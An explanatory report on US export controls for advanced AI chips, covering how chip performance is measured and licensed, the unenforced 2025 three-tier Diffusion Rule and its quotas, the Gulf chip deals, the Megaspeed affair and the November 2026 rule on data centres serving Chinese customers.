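# Export controls and the concentration of AI capability among nations

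## AI chips, computing power and how export controls work

Export controls are laws under which a government decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. They have traditionally covered weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the specialised chips used to train and run advanced AI. American companies design most of these chips, and almost every factory able to make them depends on American machines and software, so the US government can use licences to decide which countries and companies may buy them. The first rules concerned China. A January 2025 rule, which the government never enforced, would have extended the controls to most of the world.

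### What the chips do

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a fragment of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results, and most of the multiplications can happen at the same time. An AI chip such as the H100, from the Californian company Nvidia, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, with very fast memory next to them.

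By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which is modest by 2026 standards, therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed would take roughly 500 years to do this, while ten thousand of them connected by fast networks would take under three weeks.

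Running a finished model also takes chips, because each token of an answer requires a pass through the parameters. The stage between initial training and use takes chips too, as developers have the model attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. People in the field use "compute" to mean both this computing power and the chips that supply it, and "frontier" AI to mean the most capable models at any given time.

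More compute makes AI models more capable, but the amount needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that it halves every eight months, falling to one eighth after two years. More developers can therefore reach any given level of ability over time, while the most advanced models have kept requiring more compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1 appeared, with much less compute than comparable Western models. Egan sees this as part of the known trend, since matching an existing model takes less compute than developing the first one, and notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. DeepSeek's success does show that chips can't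 replace skill, but between two equally skilled developers, the one with more chips can train larger models, serve more users and run more of the experiments that lead to further gains in efficiency.

Compute also matters to governments because it depends on chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make. Algorithms and know-how, by contrast, travel in papers, downloaded files and people's heads.

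### Who makes the chips, and how US law follows them abroad

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD, Google and Amazon, also American, design others, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Designers lay out circuits with software mainly from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, which also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. TSMC's plants rely on machines from a handful of suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography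 machines that print the finest circuits. The paper also cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches a customer.

No country could make an H100 alone, but the United States supplies design software and several kinds of production machine that the leading factories currently cannot do without. The foreign direct product rule uses that dependence to extend American law to chips made abroad. It is part of the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls. A foreign-made chip powerful enough to be on the US control list falls under American law if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which any essential equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product.

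Suppose TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan, a Taiwanese firm builds it into a server, and a company in Riyadh buys the server. Although the chip never enters the United States, the seller must follow US rules and get a US licence if those rules require one for Saudi Arabia. The same would apply to a chip that a French or Indian company had designed for itself, if TSMC made it and it was powerful enough. The US government kept the rule's worldwide scope when it rewrote the controls in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

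The United States has less control over exports of chipmaking machines than over exports of chips. CSIS found that no allied country has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that most allies built their export laws around treaties on weapons of mass destruction, under which adding one item to a shared list can take up to three years. After the first chip controls, an American official conceded to Reuters that they would become less effective over time if other countries did not join. The United States responded in part by extending the rule. Since December 2024 it has covered foreign chipmaking machines sold to certain Chinese buyers if the machines contain any American-origin chip. A chip counts as American for this purpose if American machines made it, which by CSIS's reading covers effectively every chip.

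### How the rules measure a chip

To say which chips need a licence, the regulations use a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the number of bits. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a figure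 twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the regulations use only the ordinary "dense" figure.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold. A second test covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they also have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Without this test, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by selling the same computing power as a larger number of small chips.

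TPP does not account for a chip's memory or for how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it considerably better at running large models. TPP is still the best common unit available, and a quantity of mixed chips can be expressed in "H100-equivalents" by dividing their total TPP by 15,800. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre may provide up to 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents, to Chinese and certain other customers without a licence.

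### How a licence works

An export licence is permission from the US government to ship a controlled item, to re-ship it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a country. CSIS distinguishes four kinds of control that can require a licence. List-based controls apply to goods on the Commerce Control List, which lists AI chips under 3A090. End-user controls apply to organisations on the Entity List, such as Huawei. End-use controls apply to a purpose, such as making advanced chips in China, even when the goods are otherwise unrestricted. Services controls apply to the work of American citizens and companies, even when no American product is transferred.

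The party that ships the goods, which may be Nvidia, a server manufacturer or a foreign reseller, applies for the export licence. According to the National Law Review, a typical application includes a technical description, quantities and values, the names and ownership of everyone who will receive the goods, and a statement of how they will use them. For AI chips, the regulation as published by CustomsMobile also requires a purchase order and the shipment's total processing performance (TPP). Each licence is for a specific buyer, and the bureau generally limits it to the quantity on the order.

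The Bureau of Industry and Security's procedures allow the Departments of Defense, Energy and State to review any license application. But GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that poor information sharing and limited consultation compromise the integrity of the reviews.

The outcome of a license application depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they have no default answer and weigh the buyer, the use and the safeguards in each application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory speed. The exporter must certify,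 among other things, that American customers will face no delay, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will check the chips. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because a presumption of denial discourages companies from applying.

These rules apply to China because it is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Afghanistan are also on the list, and the chip rules treat Macau as if it were. The State Department decides which countries are on it, and Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* explains that its decisions apply to chips immediately. Membership can change quickly. The State Department removed Cambodia in November 2025, less than two weeks after a White House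 announcement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) corrected its own table the following February.

A buyer based in a D:5 country cannot avoid the licence requirement by opening an office elsewhere. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that the requirement applies to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. One odd result is that, under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

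### The controls on China, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and for any help that Americans gave to advanced chip production there. The original chip test covered the speed of the links between chips as well as processing power, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China a version of the H100 called the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s. To close this gap, the October 2023 rule replaced the old test with simpler thresholds based on total processing performance (TPP) and TPP per square millimetre, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also extended the licence requirement to countries outside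 the embargo list, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, through which chips might reach China. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own licences for chipmaking machines in 2023. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* concludes that the Dutch refusal to let ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines go to China should in principle keep Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips. On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to the Entity List, and a bureau rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made machines.

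### Three meanings of concentration

Critics and defenders of the controls both speak of "concentration", often without saying what is concentrated. It can mean that few countries host the chips. A data centre's location determines which country's courts and police have jurisdiction over it and which power grid must supply it. Concentration can also mean that few companies own or operate the chips, wherever they are. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Indonesia, the chips are in Indonesia, but an American company decides who uses them and on what terms. Or it can mean that few countries have a developer able to build a frontier model, which requires money, data, experienced staff and a very large number of chips available to one organisation.

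A policy can spread chips to more countries without spreading the ability to build the best models. Egan recommends that Washington keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners elsewhere with smaller amounts of compute, which would have this effect if it worked. The plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, tied to imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, would make the United Arab Emirates one of the world's main sites for compute. Whether the country also became a builder of frontier models would depend on who ran the machines and for whom.

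American companies led in chips and models before October 2022, and they have more capital than their rivals almost everywhere, so we cannot infer the effect of the controls from the location of today's data centres alone. The question is whether the US controls concentrate AI capability in the United States and a few allies more than would have happened anyway and, if so, in which of these senses, by what steps and for how long.

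## The 2025 three-tier rule and the amount of computing power it allowed each country

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions and quotas that determined who could get them. In a fact sheet released the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said the aim was to keep the technology from moving offshore and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

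Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, so no country's purchases were ever capped under it. The rule is still relevant to concentration because it specified how much computing power the US government was willing to let other countries buy.

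### Who was in each tier

Commentators call the rule's lists of countries "tiers". Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these countries could bring unlimited chips into any of them after certifying once that it would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the largest models. Tier 3 was the arms-embargoed countries plus Macau, for which the bureau kept its existing presumption of denying export licenses. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, were in Tier 2 and had a quota.

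The location of a company's headquarters mattered as well as the location of its data centre. A Polish firm would have needed a licence to buy chips for a site in Berlin, although officials would have started from a presumption of approval.

The bureau gave two tests for Tier 1. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests shared by the United States and its allies. The rule gives no country-by-country reasons, so outsiders have had to infer them from the list. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* sorts the members into the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), close Western allies, and countries essential to the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.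 The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China, particularly over export controls.

The rule put Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Greece in Tier 2 even though all six belong to NATO, so an alliance with the United States was not enough to qualify for Tier 1. CSIS infers that Washington wanted partners whose export enforcement closely matches its own, and that it doubted whether some otherwise dependable allies had the institutions or the will to prevent chips from being diverted. CSIS also reports that US partners in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia had a reputation as diversion risks, which would explain why Poland and Singapore were in Tier 2. It cites a legacy of non-alignment for India and neutrality for Switzerland. The Swiss explanation is weak, since Ireland is also militarily neutral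 and was in Tier 1. CSIS gives no reason for Israel's placement in Tier 2. Diversion risk explains the placements better than alliance does, but no single criterion explains all of them.

Tier 2 would have loosened controls for some buyers and tightened them for others. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip. The rule would have let them place small orders without one and given larger orders a presumption of approval, up to the quota. Buyers in Poland, Malaysia and Singapore had been buying freely, so the same terms would have restricted them.

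### The allowance for a Tier 2 country

Every Tier 2 country got the same total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. That is about 49,900 H100-equivalents, which CSIS priced at roughly $1.25 billion. Officials would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached the total and refuse them after that. The allocation limited the stock of chips in a country, so the country could replace chips that failed or left. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count, according to the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security set no allocation for the years after 2027. It explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that security needs, geopolitics and the industry were changing too fast.

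The allocation did not depend on a country's size, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Estonia, with 1.4 million. An allocation of 50,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draws about 70 megawatts. Malaysia, which CSIS expected to be the hardest-hit country, was on course to have about 3,500 megawatts of data centres by 2027, with nearly half of that capacity designed for advanced Nvidia chips.

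Small orders needed no licence. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents, if it certified that it was within the limit. These chips did not count towards the national allocation, as Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* confirms. The allowance renewed every January, and thirty buyers using it in full would have imported as much in one year as their country's whole three-year allocation. A country with many universities and mid-sized companies could therefore import more than its allocation suggests. The exemption did little to help anyone build a single large cluster, because the bureau counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer.

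A government could also have its country's allocation raised by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The rule's list of such countries was empty when the rule was published. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule as an attempt to formalise the use of AI exports as leverage for geopolitical and technological concessions, and the offer to double the allocation was an explicit example.

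The cap did not limit the total number of chips in a country, because chips owned by validated end users, the companies approved in advance, counted towards separate allocations. A Tier 2 country could therefore have hosted far more than 49,900 H100-equivalents if approved companies, many of them probably American, owned the rest. Of the three meanings of concentration, the cap concerned the ownership of chips more than their location.

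### The control on model weights

Limits on chips would have achieved less if a country could import a finished model. A model's parameters, or weights, are a file that anyone with a copy can run, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore began to require a licence to export the weights of "closed" models, those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Officials would by default refuse a licence for any recipient based outside Tier 1. A Tier 1 company could keep such weights in its own data centre in a Tier 2 country if it met security conditions.

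The bureau was stricter about weights than about chips because a stolen file can be copied without limit and a person who holds the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards. It put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a company in Brazil could have used the best American models but could not have held a copy of their weights.

The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US law. An Indian developer that trained a closed model above the threshold on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights abroad or even to give them to another Indian company.

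The same developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, because the bureau exempted open-weight models. In January 2025 it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being, since open weights let small research groups study safety, small companies build specialised products such as translation tools, and governments test models for themselves. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that American free-speech protections for code also make publication hard to restrict, and that nobody can effectively control weights once they are public. It compares this to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, since published weights are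 closer to the finished product than to a blueprint.

The bureau also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because there would be little reason to steal them. The National Law Review noted that the threshold would therefore rise as better open models appeared. A Chinese company that published a strong enough open model would thus have loosened the American controls on everyone's closed models. CSIS expected the exemption to push Tier 2 developers towards publishing their models openly, and thought China would gain influence as the largest contributor of open models.

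### What a full national allocation could train

Since TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length, we can estimate what an allocation could train without knowing exactly which chips fill it. Suppose a country put its whole 790 million TPP into one cluster and trained a model with 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by 16 gives 49.4 million trillion operations per second, or 4.94 × 10¹⁹. If the cluster ran for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% of its rated speed, the total would be:

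4.94 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

That is one and a half times the threshold for controlled weights, which the cluster would pass after 59 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, which developers can use for much of training, the total would double. The cap therefore allowed a Tier 2 country to train a model above the threshold, but in practice one developer would have needed every licensed chip in the country. Everyone else would have had to rely on the small-order exemption and approved companies.

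Leading developers rarely publish how much computation their models take, so the most useful comparison for 2026 is the bureau's own forecast. The bureau estimated the size of the cluster needed to train the most advanced models, then set the allocations for approved companies from outside Tier 1 to trail that estimate by about 12 months. The allocation for the start of 2027 was 5.06 billion TPP, so officials expected a frontier cluster of roughly that size in early 2026. Such a cluster would be more than six times the national allocation and would perform nearly 10²⁷ operations in the same 90 days.

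| Limit under the rule | TPP | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer per year, no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| One country with the full increase | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 9.8 × 10²⁶ |

The forecast may have been too low. In February 2025 CSIS cited a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that at least ten data center campuses of about a gigawatt each would open in the United States within two years. One gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100s, fourteen times the national allocation. Even a buyer using only the small-order exemption could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about three and a half months.

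### The effect of newer chips

CSIS argues that the cap would have become tighter as chips improved. The same 790 million TPP covers about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 13,000 of the later GB300. Assuming that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, CSIS estimates that the cap would cover only about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027.

A country that bought fewer but faster chips would not necessarily have less computing power. A B200 counts for about 36,000 TPP because it does more than twice as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so a country that filled its allocation with B200s could train the same model with fewer machines to connect. The GB300 is a partial exception because its very fast 4-bit arithmetic makes it count for about 60,000 TPP, but at 16 bits it is only a little faster than the B200. A country that filled its allocation with GB300s and trained at 16 bits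 would get about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a third less than in the first example.

The bigger effect was on a country's position relative to others. A Tier 1 country could keep buying chips, and at the rate of improvement CSIS assumes, a given number of new chips would provide about three times as much computing power at the end of 2027 as at the start of 2025. The Tier 2 allocation would stay the same. Better algorithms would partly make up for this in absolute terms. At the rate of progress Egan estimates, the same allocation could by then train a model that would have needed over twenty times as much compute three years earlier. But Tier 1 developers would also have the better algorithms, and more chips to run them on.

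### Whether the rule aimed to keep Tier 2 a generation behind

According to CSIS, the rule's stated objective was to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier. In the rule's text, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the phrase "one generation, behind" only for the allocations of approved companies. It wrote only that ordinary buyers under the national cap would be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

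The national cap was nevertheless the tighter of the two. At 790 million TPP, it fell between an approved company's allocations of 633 million for the first quarter of 2025 and 949.5 million for the second. Based on the bureau's 12-month lag, the cap was about the size of a frontier cluster in spring 2024. By the end of 2027, a country with no approved companies would have been limited to about the computing power of a frontier cluster from more than three years earlier.

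The approved companies could have had enough chips to come much closer to the frontier, but they needed the bureau's permission to train an above-threshold closed model in a Tier 2 country, according to the conditions reproduced by AGORA. The review policy for ordinary licences contained no such requirement, but companies relying on those licences did not have enough chips to train a near-frontier model. CSIS's description of the effect is therefore fair, even if it overstates what the bureau said about the national cap.

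The bureau intended to delay the spread of the most advanced weights and the largest clusters around the world. It said that "staged" diffusion would allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards. It is less clear whether its main concern was China or the Tier 2 countries themselves. The bureau wrote that the national allocations would limit diversion and encourage companies to seek approved status. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, supported the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), citing competition with China and chip smuggling. CNAS (2025), the think tank that published Egan's report, was also worried about smuggling, but it recommended keeping cap-like limits on countries able to overtake the United States, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

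Smuggling and the rise of a new rival call for different caps. A cap meant to prevent smuggling should depend on how well a country polices its resellers, and a country with strict enforcement might not need one. If the concern is a new rival, the cap should depend on a country's money and electricity, and most of the 120 countries wouldn't need one. A uniform cap of 790 million TPP suits neither purpose well, although it was simple to administer and spared the US government from naming the countries it was worried about.

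## The rules and deals that replaced the tiers

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. Industry and several US partners had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The department promised a replacement but had not settled what it would contain. No general rule followed for eighteen months. Meanwhile, companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, because some of it had restated earlier guidance.

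In practice the Bureau of Industry and Security went back to its licence requirements of October 2023. Sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5 and to groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries of national-security or missile-proliferation concern, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers in Poland, India, Malaysia and Brazil could keep ordering chips without a limit on quantity. US law still ranked countries after May 2025, but fewer of them faced a limit, and some of those could negotiate better terms with Washington.

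### The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

President Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the announcement. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, presented the plan for the five-gigawatt AI campus. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, and the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first gigawatt. Under the preliminary terms, one fifth of the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own, and to bring their rules against diversion closer to American ones.

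If the chips were B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, a year's imports would total 18 billion TPP. That is nearly 23 times the three-year allocation that the Diffusion Rule gave a Tier 2 country. G42's one-fifth share alone would be more than four times that allocation.

Saudi Arabia's agreement gave a larger role to a local company, Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years for its own data centres, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, promised to invest $600 billion in the United States and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion when he visited Washington in November 2025.

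That month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, that is 2.1 billion TPP per company, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents. Because the GB300's TPP overstates its 16-bit speed, each company's chips would match closer to 90,000 H100s in 16-bit training. Even so, each company was allowed to buy far more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all ordinary buyers in its country combined.

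Both Gulf states had been in Tier 2, and CNAS had named them as the two countries whose computing power Washington should keep limiting. They rose because they had money, electricity and a willingness to make commitments that the United States wanted. The bureau had published its two tests for Tier 1, so a government could work towards meeting them, but a country without a trillion dollars to invest had no equivalent way to follow the Gulf states.

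The agreements also affected the different kinds of concentration differently. They moved a lot of hardware out of the United States, but American companies were to receive four fifths of the chips planned for the Emirates. Humain's purchases are closer to sovereign compute, meaning chips that a state or its own companies control on its territory and under its law, although the US conditions limit that control.

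### Conditional sales to China and the withdrawn draft

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The January 2026 rule put the licensing part of this arrangement into effect by moving such sales to case-by-case review. Its ceiling of 21,000 TPP excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

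The US government collects the 25% as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must go through the United States for the required laboratory check before they go to China, and the tariff is due when they enter the country for that check. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour.

China remained at the bottom of the ranking for access to the best chips, but the US now reviewed H200 exports to China without presuming the outcome, which it had not done under Tier 3. This change has not led to lasting trade. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

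In early March 2026 the press obtained a Commerce Department draft that would have extended the Gulf method to the rest of the world. Sellers would have needed American permission to export chips almost anywhere, and the requirements would have grown with the size of the purchase. For the largest purchases, of about 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would have had to make security commitments or invest in American data centres. Even if all the chips were H100s, a purchase of that size would be four times the old national allocation. The department withdrew the draft within days.

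The draft had no tiers, but in one respect it was harder on close allies than the Diffusion Rule was. Under the Diffusion Rule, a French or Japanese company could have bought without limit after certifying itself once. Under the draft, its government would have had to negotiate for a very large cluster, much as the Emirates did. The formal requirements would have depended on the size of the purchase instead of the buyer's nationality, and the ability to invest would have determined who could meet them.

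### Pax Silica

The State Department had meanwhile started Pax Silica, a partnership covering the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had joined by the end of February 2026. The declaration is a statement of shared aims and creates no right to buy chips.

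Its membership differs a good deal from Tier 1. Five of the early members, Singapore, Israel, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had been in Tier 2, while most of the European countries in Tier 1 were absent at the start. Less than a year after Singapore signed, the United States added it to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips, which suggests that the group was not the start of a new ranking based on what a country contributes to the supply chain. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) points to the tension between that decision and Washington's technology diplomacy in Southeast Asia.

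### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

All the controls described so far applied to the movement of chips. A Chinese company that could not import a B200 could rent one in Malaysia over the internet, because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not regard cloud computing as an export. The bureau took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia could therefore lawfully sell computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

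Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the best-known case. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and later bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across the region. American officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that Commerce had opened their investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported $787m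 of Nvidia hardware after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces part of a December 2025 statement in which the company said that the bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has also called the diversion claims "debunked". On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). This position is more cautious than the earlier one, because a company certain of where its chips were would have less need to count them.

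Further events turned the affair into a political crisis in the autumn of 2026. In October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, a claim China's embassy called a groundless smear. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, then acknowledged an intimate relationship with her and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia says it has no reason to think that its secrets or national security were compromised.

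The later imports suggest that a determined buyer can get chips even when the manufacturer refuses to sell, presumably through resellers, but they do not prove that any chip reached China. The most obvious use of the hardware would have been to rent it to Chinese customers from Malaysia, and the bureau's established position did not treat that as smuggling. Four days after Jensen Huang's resignation, the bureau published a rule that changed that position.

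### The licence for data centres with Chinese customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" has been the government's term for artificial intelligence since a recent executive order.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen such a rule come from outside the bureau (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027.

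Its central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country, if the seller knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The location of the customer's ultimate parent counts, as it already did for sales of chips. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

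The same limit corresponds to about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s. Running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster performs about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. It would need eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, and it has about 1/400 of the computing power officials had expected a frontier cluster to have in early 2026. The limit is high enough for Chinese companies to do ordinary business computing and small experiments abroad, but too low for them to train a leading model without American permission.

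An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings, because the bureau adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work across a network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from the rest. The rule appears to leave a gap, because a Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips would be of little use for a single large training run, in which chips must exchange data constantly, but they could serve many users of a finished model.

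The obligation also continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". All data centres will have to investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network or products in an online shop.

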